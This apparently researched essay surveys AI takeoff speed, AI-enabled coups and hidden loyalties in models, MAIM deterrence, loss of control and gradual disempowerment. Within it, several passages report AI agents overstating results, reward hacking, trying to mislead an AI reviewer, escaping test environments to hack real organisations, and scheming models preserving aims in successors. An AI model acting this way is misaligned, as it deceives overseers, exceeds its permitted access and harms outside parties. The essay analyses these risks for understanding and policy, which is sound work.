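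Benchmark scores did not jump at the same time. According to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), METR hypothesized on 5 December that models may differ in how much they gain from producing longer answers, which could hide an improvement in prediction.

The divergence between the two measures isn't very surprising, because the loss leaves out a large part of training. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) explains that the loss doesn't depend on reinforcement learning, the stage in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. In *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, Lorica (2026) points out that two older OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had about the same loss but scored 127 and 149 for capability. If a model can get much better without its loss changing, the loss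 can presumably also improve without an equal gain on benchmarks.

The sevenfold figure may also have an ordinary cause. In *gw's Shortform* (2026), the commenter gw argues that OpenAI failed to scale up its pretraining for about two years and then solved the problem. OpenAI's Greg Brockman described the model that arrived around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If so, the old pace was artificially slow and the new one artificially fast, so the average across both periods is a better guide to the underlying pace. If the slow decline lasted three and a half years and the fast one nine months, the loss fell by about 0.046 a year overall, only twice the slow rate. gw doesn't claim to have proved this, but calls it the hypothesis to beat. This explanation seems at least as likely as a sudden sevenfold gain from AI research assistants.

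OpenAI's disclosure makes Anthropic's redactions a little harder to defend. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, acknowledged that the data gave competitors a clearer picture of where OpenAI stood, but thought shared safety measures were more urgent (quoted in Mowshowitz, 2026, *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*). Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published his company's loss curve on 4 December. Companies can evidently publish at least some of the data they regard as sensitive.

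Epoch AI tested whether AI can invent a better way to train AI, which is more central to the feedback loop (Owen and Bye, 2026, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*). It chose a method that human researchers had recently published, in which a model teaches itself from its previous mistakes. AI agents that had never seen the paper had to discover a method of their own that improved a model as much, and could spend thousands of dollars' worth of computing time on experiments. GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain, and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Both overstated their results, which would be a serious problem for a company that relied on AI to report on its own research.

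This is consistent with METR's estimate, because an assistant that implements ten ideas a day can greatly speed up a research team without producing any good ideas itself. The test also covers only one invention, and the companies have stronger models in-house. But the result does suggest that, as of October, AI research still depended on people for something, and that the simple case in which AI does all the research was some way off.

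### Ord's case against an explosion

Toby Ord thinks recursive self-improvement will probably not cause an intelligence explosion, though he considers one a credible possibility. He explained why to Wiblin on 2 July, four months before METR published its assessment.

How much AI can speed up AI research depends largely on what kind of research progress requires. It may mostly require what Ord calls hill climbing, where researchers make small changes to existing systems and keep the ones that help. Current models may be able to do that, and Ord accepts that growth could then be explosive. But progress may instead depend on rare creative ideas, such as building intelligence from networks of simple units (connectionism), and Ord says AI hasn't shown that it can produce these. He makes a similar point about mathematics, where AI can prove a statement it is given but hasn't shown that it can create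 a new theory like Claude Shannon's information theory, which answered questions nobody could have asked before he invented it.

He also suspects that models are less capable than they seem. He finds them useful, but expects at least one blatant error in every hour of conversation, plus others that only a specialist would notice. Companies train models to give answers that users find convincing, and he worries that as models learn to avoid mistakes people can detect, their answers may be getting vaguer instead of more accurate. If so, researchers could easily overestimate how much AI is helping them. They may also learn less, because someone who hands a four-hour task to an AI saves the time but misses the understanding they would have gained by doing it, and nothing speeds up the thinking that goes on during sleep and breaks.

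METR's findings weaken some of these objections. If AI has come close to doubling Anthropic's rate of progress, its errors and its effect on people's learning haven't been bad enough to prevent that. The wave of AI results in mathematics since the interview also makes it harder to argue that models are mostly good at sounding right, at least where a computer can check the work. But the argument about rare ideas is still good, and Epoch's test modestly supports it. Ord never denied that self-improvement could speed up progress temporarily, and thinks even this could be dangerous. We would expect to see a year at double speed at the start of either an explosion or a boost that later fades.

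Finally, he argues that even if an explosion happens, the resulting superintelligence would still need experience. He compares a new superintelligence to an exceptionally bright graduate. It could be the best entry-level applicant for any job, but it wouldn't yet know a particular company's culture or have lived through a business cycle there. He estimates that it would take six months to twenty years, depending on the job, before it could perform at a senior level. Many copies could learn faster by pooling their experience, but they couldn't learn from events that haven't happened yet.

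### When the physical world changes

METR measured progress in software. Faster software research does not automatically lead to more factories or better batteries, so knowing when AGI will arrive would not settle how fast takeoff will be. Cotra thinks disagreement about takeoff has become harder to notice. A decade ago, people argued about whether AGI was twenty years away or more than a century. Now even many who doubt the extreme risks expect something they call AGI within a few years.

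Suppose two people both expect AI to automate all the intellectual work of science by the end of 2028. One thinks physical technology will then advance 1.25 times as fast as it did at the old human pace, and the other thinks it will advance 50 times as fast. By the end of 2032, the first expects five years' worth of progress at the old pace and the second expects 200. They would give the same date in a survey about AGI but prepare for very different worlds.

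Economic forecasts are split in the same way. Cotra notes that some people expect AGI to keep rich economies growing at 2% a year for a while longer, or to add perhaps half a percentage point. An economy doubles in 35 years at 2% and in 28 years at 2.5%, a difference most people would barely notice from one year to the next. Others expect AI to become something like an advanced alien species within a few years. Part of this gap comes from different definitions of AGI. People who predict the earliest dates often mean a milder version of it, so they seem to expect a longer takeoff than they really do.

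In a slow takeoff, people would see robots and new factories before the most capable AI arrived. Before a fast one, AI would be improving its own software while physical technology barely changed, so someone waiting for visible changes in the economy before taking AI seriously would get very little warning.

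## Domination by one company or one state

Rapid progress in software could give one company or country a huge advantage before outsiders see any change in its factories or armies. Even if its AI obeyed every instruction, the result could be hegemony, meaning lasting dominance by one company, state or small group over all others. Making AI more obedient increases this danger, even though it solves the problem of systems that disobey their owners.

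### Why rulers need people

Anyone who seizes power, or keeps it illegally, normally needs many people to cooperate. Soldiers have to follow orders, officials have to carry out policies, and workers have to keep producing things the government can tax, and all of them can refuse. On the submarine B-59, one officer's refusal kept the captain from firing a nuclear torpedo. If an AI loyal only to the captain had controlled the torpedo, nobody could have stopped him by refusing.

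AI that could do most jobs would let a ruler manage without the support of workers, taxpayers and police. Strikes put little pressure on a ruler if machines do the work, and a government that lives off the income from data centres has less reason to keep taxpayers content. Any member of a secret police force of fifty thousand might defect, but surveillance software needs only a few operators. The software also doesn't retire or die, so it could keep enforcing a dictator's wishes after the dictator's death, when many dictatorships loosen or collapse.

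A company or state trying to seize power would still need people to guard prisoners and hold buildings until robots could do so. People's ability to check that power by refusing to cooperate would therefore weaken gradually, starting with office work such as surveillance and military planning.

### How a small group could use AI to take over

Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar describe three routes to a coup in their 2025 report *AI-Enabled Coups*. In one, a leader openly replaces people with AI systems loyal to that leader alone. A president might buy drones and command software that follow presidential orders even when the orders are illegal. Each purchase could pass for ordinary modernisation. This route suits heads of state best, since they already control the army's budget.

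Another route to domination is to give a model a hidden loyalty. Someone who helps train a model could teach it to serve a particular person while behaving normally in every test. If the army then adopted the model, that person would have a secret hold over the army. The loyalty could also spread to later models. In *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, an interview with Rob Wiblin, Ord warns that a scheming model could preserve its aims in the successor it helps design, and so compromise a whole line of models. He was talking about a model with misaligned aims of its own, but an aim planted by an insider could be passed on in the same way.

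The remaining route is exclusive access to the strongest systems. A few executives or officials might have thousands of copies of a model that nobody else can use, and use them to find vulnerabilities in military networks, design weapons and plan the takeover. Everyone else would have to defend themselves with weaker models. The group would only have to switch off the restrictions that apply to ordinary users, without tampering with the AI's loyalties.

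A company that openly tried to take control would face a government that can arrest its staff and cut off its electricity, so it would probably need hidden loyalties or allies in government. In *Keep the Future Human*, Aguirre (2025) expects superhuman AI to draw much of the economy into a handful of giant companies, which governments may take over or which may in effect take over governments. Ord thinks that the longer the transition takes, the more likely national or international projects are to displace the companies. It may therefore matter less whether a company or a state is ahead today than whether anyone can still refuse to cooperate with whoever ends up in control.

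### From a lead in AI to a decisive advantage

At the national level, the danger is that one state gains a decisive strategic advantage, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as technological and other advantages sufficient to achieve complete world domination. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) describe the usual reasoning for how this could happen in *Against racing to AGI*. AGI would automate most labour, large numbers of AI systems would speed up economic growth and technological progress, and the resulting economic and technological superiority would then become military superiority.

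The last step is the most doubtful. Wars still depend on manufacturing large numbers of weapons. Nuclear deterrence might also survive. Delaney points out in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence* that a country can keep its nuclear command systems off every outside network, and that even an exotic attack, such as tiny drones jamming missile launchers, would probably miss some. Dozens of warheads might be left for retaliation, and a country that can still destroy its rival's cities isn't fully dominated, even if its software is far behind.

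How bad the outcome would be depends first on the size of the lead. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum suggest that no single step in AI ability may be decisive. A country at level 30 might dominate one at level 15 but not one at level 29. Reaching superintelligence a week before anyone else would then give very little advantage. However, a small lead could grow. Ord notes that when progress is steady, a developer that starts a year behind stays about a year behind, but if AI starts to improve itself, the leader could quickly be many years ahead in effect.

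How long the lead lasts also matters. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think followers can shorten it in several ways, such as training their own models on the answers of the leader's model (distillation) or stealing that model. On a common five-level scale of computer security, AI companies are thought to be at level two or three, and only level five would stop the best-resourced states. A thief still needs enough chips to run and improve the model, and Delaney thinks China's chip shortage could keep it behind even if it had the same models as the United States.

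Some dominance can be reversed. The United States had a monopoly on nuclear weapons from 1945 until the Soviet Union tested its own bomb in 1949, and did not use that monopoly to rule the world. A company that controls 90% of the AI market is a serious problem, but a legislature can still break it up. A ruler who no longer needs soldiers or taxpayers is much harder to remove. The company or state with the most advanced AI could also sabotage everyone else's, and a lead that would otherwise have lasted months could become permanent.

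Delaney doubts that any promise of restraint the United States made before gaining a decisive advantage would bind it afterwards, because the usual international pressure would no longer work. He does point out that even with such an advantage, the United States could still lose cities or the gains from trade if it crushed China. It might reasonably decide against doing so, but that possibility would give China little reassurance.

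### Threatening to sabotage the leader

In *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025), Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed deterring any such attempt through mutual assured AI malfunction, or MAIM, named after the Cold War's "mutual assured destruction". If one state sought sole dominance through AI, its rivals would sabotage the project, perhaps starting with cyberattacks and going as far as missile strikes on data centres. The threat is meant to stop any state from trying. The three think this is already roughly the situation and that governments should make it more stable. They would combine deterrence with keeping dangerous AI away from terrorists and building up their own country's strength in AI.

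Delaney, a researcher at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, splits the prediction into three claims, with the United States as the leader and China as the saboteur. He gives a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone builds superintelligence. He gives a 60% chance that, if China expects this, its attacks will delay American AI by at least six months, and a 60% chance that the United States will then back down rather than risk a world war. Multiplying these gives about a 25% chance that all three claims hold.

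The same figures imply a 42% chance (0.7 × 0.6) that China attacks effectively. In 40% of those cases the United States doesn't back down, so there is a 17% chance of a confrontation between nuclear powers in which neither side has yielded, compared with a 25% chance that the scheme succeeds. Delaney's inputs are personal guesses, but anyone who finds MAIM attractive should want success to be much more likely than such a confrontation.

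Michael Mazarr of RAND, a research institute that advises the US government, thinks the threat isn't believable. He argues in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence* that neither country could hit hundreds of AI targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. He adds that the prospect of mutual destruction kept the peace in the Cold War because neither side could gain by striking first, whereas MAIM requires each side to be ready to strike first all the time. Delaney is less sure that the targets would be so hard to hit, because computing power is still quite centralised and fairly easy to damage.

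Mazarr's better objection is that nobody would know when to attack. There is no agreed point at which an AI project becomes intolerable, and Delaney notes that a country could add chips gradually and never give its rival an obvious reason to act. He also says that a vague threshold can still deter. Russia doesn't know exactly which incursion would lead a NATO country to shoot down its aircraft, so it is more careful. But radar can detect aircraft, and AI progress is harder to observe. Even with Anthropic's cooperation, METR could estimate the company's pace only roughly. A foreign intelligence service would have to make a similar judgement from outside, and its government could go to war on the basis of it.

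Mazarr instead proposes that both countries promise not to attack each other's AI, watch each other closely, stay near the front of AI development, and make their infrastructure and societies harder to damage. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), also from RAND, likewise favours resilience. Its strategy aims to avoid disaster whatever course AI takes and to leave leaders as many options as possible, rather than to win the race or restrict its pace.

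Stronger power grids and hospital networks are useful whether AGI comes in 2028 or 2050, which is an advantage when nobody knows the date. They would be much less useful against a country that was decades ahead. Mazarr doesn't expect any country to get that far ahead, because he thinks superintelligence will arrive in a thousand small steps and unevenly across fields. The unevenness is well supported, since METR found in November that models were much weaker at judgement than at coding. His confidence that the steps will be spread over a long period looks less justified after METR's findings at Anthropic.

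### Racing in order to dominate

Some people conclude instead that if a decisive advantage is possible, a democracy should get it first. Ord objects that this ignores the other side's best response. If the United States were close to a technology that could neutralise China's nuclear weapons or force a change of regime, China would have a strong incentive to strike before the technology was ready. He compares this to a missile defence that could make an opponent's arsenal useless, which may tempt the opponent to use the arsenal while it still works.

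Ord's objection is weaker if Mazarr is right that such strikes are impractical. But Mazarr also thinks that no country will get a sudden chance at hegemony, which would remove most of the reason to race. Racing to dominate makes sense only if a country can pull ahead too fast for its rival to react, hide its lead from the rival's spies, and keep control of its own AI. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that these conditions conflict, because the faster AI improves, the more likely its developers are to lose control of it.

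They also model the choice as a game. Each country gets 3 points if neither races and 1 if both do. If only one races, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. These values are adapted from the usual prisoner's dilemma, in which a lone racer gets 4 and two racers get 2 each. They lower both payoffs to account for the dangers of a race and the doubts about a decisive advantage, and conclude that racing is no longer the dominant strategy.

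That is true only in a narrow sense. On those numbers, racing is never worse than restraint and is better whenever the rival races, so a country that couldn't influence its rival should still race. Their case also depends on their claim that one country's restraint makes the other less likely to race. Suppose the rival races with probability q if you race and p if you don't. Racing is then worth 3 − 2q and restraint 3 − 3p, so restraint is better if p is less than two thirds of q. For example, if the rival is 60% likely to race when you race, your restraint has to bring that below 40%.

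Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum warn against reading much into the exact values. Their order matters more, and it could change if, as the two suggest, a race between two countries that risks extinction may be worse than losing. Holding back would then be better even against a rival who is certain to race. People may therefore disagree about racing because they disagree about how likely AI is to escape control.

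### How large the gaps were in late 2026

The public evidence doesn't show any company close to a decisive lead. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) gives scores from the testing firm Artificial Analysis as of 23 October. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 scored 58 points, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra and Google's Gemini 4 Argon each scored 53. Kimi is an open-weight model, so anyone can download it and run it on their own computers.

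Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, measures the lag as the number of days an open-weight model took to match a score that a closed model had already reached. On 3 December he put Kimi 93 days behind and Amazon's Ergo 177. Epoch AI found an average lag of four months since January. *How far behind are open models?*, which draws on 17 benchmarks, found a lag of four to six months on public tests but eight to ten on private ones. The longer estimate is probably more accurate, because developers can tune their models to public tests.

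What such a lag is worth depends on takeoff speed. Suppose two countries have equal physical technology, and one automates all the intellectual work of science before the other. Until the follower catches up, the leader's technology advances several times faster than the old human pace while the follower's advances at that pace. The leader's advantage at the end of the lag, in years of progress at the old pace, would be:

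| Lag | Technology 1.25 times as fast | 10 times as fast | 50 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 93 days (Kimi K3.1 Pro) | 23 days | 2.3 years | 12.5 years |
| 4 months (Epoch AI's average) | 1 month | 3 years | 16 years |
| 9 months (private tests) | 2 months | 7 years | 37 years |

A lag of a few months is therefore reassuring only to people who expect a fairly slow takeoff. In the right-hand column, even the smallest gap might decide a war. The table also applies only if the follower arrives on schedule and the leader does nothing to stop it.

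Gaps can also open quickly. In October, Kimi was three points behind the best closed model on Artificial Analysis's main index. By 4 December, it was 11 to 12 points behind the top models, according to EconoTimes' *Moonshot AI’s Kimi K3.1 Pro Reached a Proprietary U.S. Model Level* (2026). If Artificial Analysis scored models the same way on both dates, the leaders pulled well ahead in six weeks. Kimi took 93 days to match an older model. Nobody knows how long it will take to match the leading models from December.

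All these comparisons also leave out models that companies keep to themselves. METR's assessment showed that Anthropic has such models. If a company uses its best model internally for three months before releasing it, a follower three months behind the public models is six months behind the company's best internal model. The followers have unreleased models as well, so the gap could be larger or smaller than the public one. But companies already have a mild form of exclusive access, which is the route to a coup that needs the least preparation.

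The October scores are also more reassuring about the risk of domination by one company than by one country. Three of the four developers are American. Competition among them makes it harder for any one to dominate the others, but it does nothing to stop the United States from dominating everyone else, especially if its government took over all three American developers.

### Precautions that work against each other

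Limiting AI development to fewer organizations could make it safer. A single project has no domestic competitor to beat, so it can stop for a month to investigate a strange result. It has one set of models to guard, and inspectors have one place to visit. But a single project also gives a few people exclusive access to the strongest AI, and one insider with a hidden aim could corrupt the model that the whole country relies on.

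If development is spread out so that dozens of companies and countries have similar models, a would-be dictator faces opponents who are about as well equipped. But the same models are then available to terrorists, and every developer has a reason to hurry. Nobody can recall an open-weight model after people have downloaded it, so a government that regrets choosing openness can't reverse the decision. Concentrating development may be just as hard to undo, because the people in charge of the project will have the means to resist.

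The conflict is clearest in computer security. Better protection keeps models away from criminals, but it also protects the leader's advantage and hides its progress from worried rivals. Delaney therefore gives opposite advice depending on the goal. Someone who wants MAIM to work should leave security below level five and build data centres in remote places, where sabotage would kill fewer people. Someone who prefers an American lead should harden the data centres and invest in training spread over many sites. Mazarr, who wants neither a race nor a threat of sabotage, also wants to harden and disperse data centres.

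Nobody has the figures needed to judge whether concentrating AI development in a single project is worthwhile. Suppose doing so cut the chance of losing control of AI by four percentage points but raised the chance of permanent domination by six. It would be worthwhile only if losing control were more than one and a half times as bad as permanent domination. Someone who thinks loss of control means extinction may easily accept that it is, but someone who thinks it means years of damaging accidents won't.

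Even if only a few organizations hold the models, authority over them can be divided. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar recommend rules against AI helping with coups, checks for hidden loyalties, and giving several independent bodies access to powerful systems. A company could require approval from people outside its leadership before anyone used its strongest model without the usual restrictions. METR's weeks at Anthropic show that outsiders can get some access, although only on the company's terms. Inspectors with legal powers wouldn't need the company's consent, but inspectors who answer to the president can't do much about a president who wants to stay in office, so some would have to answer to courts or to the opposition in the legislature.

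## Loss of human control, sudden or gradual

Loss of control means that people can no longer correct, stop or direct the AI systems that matter. It is a different danger from an AI system that obeys only its owner, which can make that owner too powerful. Control could be lost suddenly, if an AI with the wrong aims turned against people and took over. It could also be lost gradually, if people handed over one job after another to AI until institutions no longer needed people. The gradual loss could happen even if every system did what its users asked.

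### How a sudden takeover would happen

Several things would have to go wrong in turn for people to lose control of an AI. Training gives the AI aims that nobody intended, and testing doesn't reveal them. The company that trained it then gives it wide access to computers and money, and by the time people notice the problem they can no longer correct it.

Researchers understand fairly well how training can go wrong. Companies reward a model for answers that a grader scores highly, and graders make mistakes. Suppose an honest attempt at a hard problem succeeds 5% of the time, while a fake solution gets past the grader 10% of the time. Training then rewards faking twice as often as honest work, and the model learns to fake. This is called reward hacking, and recent models still do it. *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* (Mowshowitz, 2026) describes OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra as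 very good at pursuing what an AI grader will rate highly, which might not be what the user wanted.

A takeover would need an AI that pursues some goal of its own for a long time and across many tasks, and a habit of cheating is not yet such a goal. Bensinger and colleagues think superintelligence is very likely to pursue goals, and very likely to pursue the wrong ones. This is an extrapolation with some basis, because companies want agents that persist with long projects, but an agent could be good at long projects without having any goal that outlasts them.

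Testing whether an AI would go rogue is difficult because developers cannot safely put it in a situation where it could succeed. Carlsmith (2025), in *Giving AIs safe motivations*, calls these situations "dangerous inputs". Developers can practise on safe inputs, but good behaviour there has to carry over to the dangerous ones. If a model behaves well in 10,000 tests, they can be about 95% confident that it misbehaves less than 3 times in 10,000 in similar situations. But a model that would misbehave only when it could succeed in going rogue would also pass all 10,000 tests.

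There is some evidence that models try to hide what they are doing. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) set AI agents to work on alignment research and monitored 1,601 of their attempts, catching cheating in 39. In eight of those, the agent tried to mislead the AI reviewer that had to approve its plan. One agent planned to imitate a test it was not allowed to copy, and reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern". The monitor could read that reasoning, and Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. The claim that an AI could hide an aim through months of testing is still an extrapolation, although an AI that succeeded would leave no evidence.

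Wide access is much less speculative. Companies already connect agents to the internet, and Claude leads about a quarter of Anthropic's AI research. Chen and colleagues had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model. An AI with bad aims could pass them on through the training data it creates. Access also depends on testing, and a model that passed by hiding something would get the same access as an honest one.

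In every publicly known incident, people could still correct the AI. Bensinger and colleagues expect AI to go far beyond human ability soon after reaching it. They cite the board game Go, where within a year AI went from never beating even the weakest professionals to never losing to the best. Go may be a poor guide, because a program can play itself millions of times under fixed rules but can't practise taking over a country. Still, an AI might become very hard to correct without being superhuman at everything, for instance if it had copied itself to outside computers or if banks and hospitals couldn't run without it.

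### The incidents of summer 2026

In July 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic disclosed that their models had got out of test environments and into other organisations' systems. Kervin (2026), in *The AI did exactly what it was told, and that's the problem*, reports that OpenAI's models hacked a startup to cheat on a benchmark, and that nobody had told them not to. About a week after OpenAI's disclosure, Anthropic said that Claude had reached the open internet during cybersecurity tests and broken into three real organisations. Horne (2026), in *Anthropic found Claude hacking real companies during supposedly sealed tests*, reports that one model uploaded malware that ran on 15 systems before it was removed.

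The word "escaped" in the headline of ABC News' *Anthropic says its AI models escaped test and hacked 3 organizations* (2026) fits OpenAI's case better than Anthropic's. OpenAI's models got out by exploiting a zero-day vulnerability, a flaw unknown to the software's makers. Anthropic called its own case a containment failure because people had not properly sealed the environment.

The incidents are strong evidence that the models have skills an AI would need if it were trying to avoid correction. OpenAI's models defeated a barrier that people had built to contain them, and both companies' models got into systems that their owners presumably wanted to protect.

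These incidents are much weaker evidence of dangerous aims. OpenAI's models were trying to get a better score. Anthropic was testing cybersecurity skills, so breaking into computers was close to the task it had set. A model could do all of this without any plan beyond finishing its task.

That is only partly reassuring. A human security tester who strayed into a stranger's network would normally stop and call someone. The models kept going, and Anthropic conceded that Claude's actions "fall short of ideal behavior". These models evidently don't stay within unstated limits reliably, and no company can state every limit in advance. An AI that broke into a bank to finish a harmless task could do as much damage as one trying to rob it.

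Anthropic also found its incidents late. It reviewed its tests only after OpenAI's disclosure, so its models had apparently entered three organisations without anyone at the company noticing. A developer can't correct an agent if it doesn't know the agent has done something wrong.

### How well alignment methods work

Researchers can already reduce many known failures, and AI can help them do it. Chen and colleagues, most of whom work with Anthropic, chose ten failures, including deception, sycophancy (agreeing with users who are wrong) and jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into giving harmful answers). For each failure, five agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 had up to 48 hours to reduce it in a small model. An agent would propose a training method, train the model for about half an hour on one chip, and score it on three to five tests.

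The score on each test was the share of the possible improvement that a method achieved. For example, if a model is honest 40% of the time and training raises this to 70%, the method closes half of the gap to 100%. The agents tried to raise the geometric mean of these scores, which is zero if any one test shows no improvement, so they couldn't do well by improving on one test and neglecting the others.

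The best methods reduced all ten failures. They also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large, and they mostly still worked when an auditing tool called Petri tried to provoke bad behaviour over several turns of conversation. Experienced safety researchers had submitted ideas for seven of the failures, and the agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven, after an average of 6.4 hours. Chen and colleagues admit that this comparison favours the agents. The agents could try about 150 methods and keep the highest-scoring one, while the 28 researchers had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not revise it after seeing results.

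Sonnet 5's work on the early version of Opus 4.8 was closest to real use. In about 60 hours, Sonnet 5 raised that version's alignment score to 65%, compared with 72% for the Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released after full alignment training. This is impressive for a slightly weaker model using only about 2,400 training examples, although the early version had already received some alignment training and the score covers only the ten failures.

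All of these gains depended on having a good test. Chen and colleagues didn't check whether the gains would survive extensive further training on other tasks, and they worry about failures too new or rare for anyone to have written a test for them. Some failures may appear only after an agent has worked for days. One chip can run 48 experiments a day if each takes half an hour, but only ten a month if each takes three days. Alignment could then improve more slowly than capability, where feedback is easier to get.

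Models have been bad at judging which research is worth doing when there is no test to settle it. Baig, Joren and Benton (2026), in *TASTE*, asked experienced researchers to rate AI safety proposals and kept 92 pairs with a clear difference in ratings. The best model, Claude Fable 5, picked the higher-rated proposal 60% of the time, compared with an estimated 77% for human researchers. With 92 pairs, the standard error for guessing is about 5 percentage points, so a score of 60% is unlikely to be luck, but could be. Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol scored close to chance, although both were among the best models on general tests of AI agents.

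The human ratings are also not very reliable. Baig and colleagues estimate that researchers agreed only 53% of the time before they discussed the proposals, and reached 77% partly by keeping only the clearest cases. A commenter under the forum version of *TASTE* calculated that people spent about ten minutes on each proposal, and thought that Fable used very little reasoning and no web search. Both the people and Fable might do better with more effort. For now, a company would be unwise to let AI choose its safety research, and even its experts might struggle to agree on whether the AI had chosen well. *Six Thoughts On AI Safety* (2025) had already warned against expecting an "AI scientist" to solve safety.

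Models do much better when the goal is a score. In *TasteVal* (Sherburn, 2026), models designed experiments for eight fixed problems in AI research, and a separate coding agent ran them. Claude Opus 5.5 used computing power 2.3 times as efficiently as the best human experts (95% interval 1.15 to 4.37), at about a thirtieth of the cost. The models' efficiency has doubled roughly every three months since December 2025, but their final results have improved no faster than before.

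*TasteVal* and *TASTE* measure different skills, so the contrast doesn't prove that AI will speed up capability research more than safety research. But it fits Chen and colleagues' worry, because it is easier to score whether a model has become more capable than whether its aims are safe.

### Why people read the same failures differently

Some people think these failures are ordinary faults that companies can fix. Simmons (2026) reports in *Anthropic AI Testing Mishap Underscores Need for Stronger Operational Controls, Experts Say* that security experts concluded organisations need better operational controls. In practice, that means sealing the test environment properly and limiting what an agent can reach. Chen and colleagues' results support this view, since bad behaviours that researchers can measure seem fairly easy to train away.

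Others see early signs of a problem that will grow with capability. Mowshowitz had thought that models no longer badly misjudged what users want, but then Astra, a more intelligent model, brought the problem back. He calls its high intelligence and low wisdom a "nightmare combination" at a time when companies are handing AI research over to AI. One disappointing model is limited evidence of a trend, but it shows that newer models don't automatically behave better.

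The two sides can agree on every test result and still disagree about what caused it. Suppose training cuts the share of tests in which a model lies from 20% to 2%. The model may have become more honest, or it may have learned to recognise tests. Chen and colleagues' unseen tests and audits make the second explanation less likely. In their experiments with larger models, they also rejected methods that made a model better at noticing it was being tested. But the audits were themselves tests, so they can't establish how a model would behave if it had a real chance to escape.

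Total harm can also rise while models become more reliable. If agents do something seriously wrong in one task out of 100,000 and companies run 10 million tasks a day, there are 100 serious failures a day. If the failure rate then falls tenfold while the number of tasks rises a hundredfold, there are 1,000 a day, and the agents responsible can do more damage. Someone who expects people to catch and repair each failure will expect safety costs to grow, while someone who thinks one failure could put an AI beyond correction will expect a growing chance of catastrophe.

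### Decker's case that extinction is not close

In *Three Points About AI Safety*, the economics blogger Decker (2026) argued on 2 November that for at least three years there is no realistic path to AI killing everyone. Mechanize, an AI company, sponsored the post, though Decker says this did not affect his views.

Decker's best argument is that an AI that killed everyone today would soon lose its power supply and chip factories, because there are nowhere near enough robots to run them. A self-interested AI would therefore wait. He also thinks a sudden leap in ability is unlikely, because each new model has needed far more computing power than the last. And he thinks a hostile AI would have to keep its plan secret from other AIs for a long time. The only realistic threats he sees are hacking that convinces the great powers they are at war, and people using AI to make biological weapons.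 He considers both unlikely, and expects billions in economic damage rather than the end of civilisation.

The robot argument is good, but it covers only an AI that cares about surviving. It doesn't apply to a terrorist, or to an AI whose badly chosen goal doesn't depend on what happens afterwards. The argument about computing power now looks weaker because METR's assessment, published three days after the post, found that Anthropic had sped up without faster growth in training compute.

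Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment has worked, because the AIs that monitor other AIs might be scheming with them. He is probably right, but this makes it harder to argue that those monitors would catch a hostile AI. So his confidence about the next three years has to rest mostly on what AI still can't do in the physical world.

Even if Decker is right, people could lose control of an AI well before anyone dies. An AI that needed human workers until 2035 could become impossible to correct in 2028 while remaining useful in the years between. Decker's three-year period ends in November 2029, so a safeguard that takes four years to build would be late if the danger began then.

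### Losing control without a rebellion

People could also lose control without any AI turning against them. Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues (2025) argue in *Gradual Disempowerment* that economies and governments serve people fairly well partly because people steer them on purpose, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy. Economies and governments also depend on people's work, so they have to keep people reasonably healthy, educated and cooperative. In the United States, about 60% of GDP goes to paying for labour, and consumer spending is about 70% of GDP. If AI replaces that labour, people have less money to spend and less work to withhold.

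Humans could lose control without anyone intending it. A firm that insists on human approval for every decision may lose business to one that doesn't, and a country that keeps human officials and soldiers may fall behind rivals that replace them with AI. People also have less reason to spend years learning a job that AI will soon do, which leaves employers with fewer skilled people and more reason to use AI.

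Culture could drift in a similar way. Ideologies have always needed human followers, so one that ruined its followers tended to disappear with them. If AI systems write and pass on most of what circulates, a harmful idea could keep spreading without human followers. Kulveit and colleagues give the early and fairly harmless example of Sydney, a moody, sometimes hostile character that emerged in Microsoft's Bing chatbot in 2023. Users' posts and news stories about Sydney entered the training data of later models, and even models from other companies easily slip into similar behaviour.

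The mechanism is clearest in government. Imagine a country whose tax revenue changes like this as AI takes over most work:

| | Before automation | After automation |
|---|---|---|
| Tax on wages and workers' spending | 80 | 10 |
| Tax on companies, mostly AI companies after automation | 20 | 290 |
| Total revenue | 100 | 300 |
| Revenue lost if half the workers strike for a year | 40% | Under 2% |

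Before automation, the government has to avoid alienating its workers, because a strike would do it serious harm that it would hardly notice afterwards. It would also have less reason to invest in people. Suppose a school programme costs 5 and originally brings in 8 in extra tax on wages. If wages yield only an eighth as much tax, the programme brings in 1, and it survives only if voters insist on it or officials value it.

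The government could use its new wealth to pay everyone a generous income. But it would no longer depend on workers' taxes, and it could threaten to cut off their income. Kulveit and colleagues describe this as shifting a burden, because redistribution solves the economic problem by making people rely on a government that has fewer reasons to listen to them. Elections might continue, but politicians who relied on AI to draft and explain laws might not fully understand what they were passing.

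Countries that live on oil revenue instead of taxes, known as rentier states, offer some support for this argument, because their rulers tend to depend less on citizens' consent. The outcome isn't inevitable, since Norway has had large oil revenues for decades and is still a democracy. But Norway was a democracy before it found the oil, and it still has human police, who can refuse orders.

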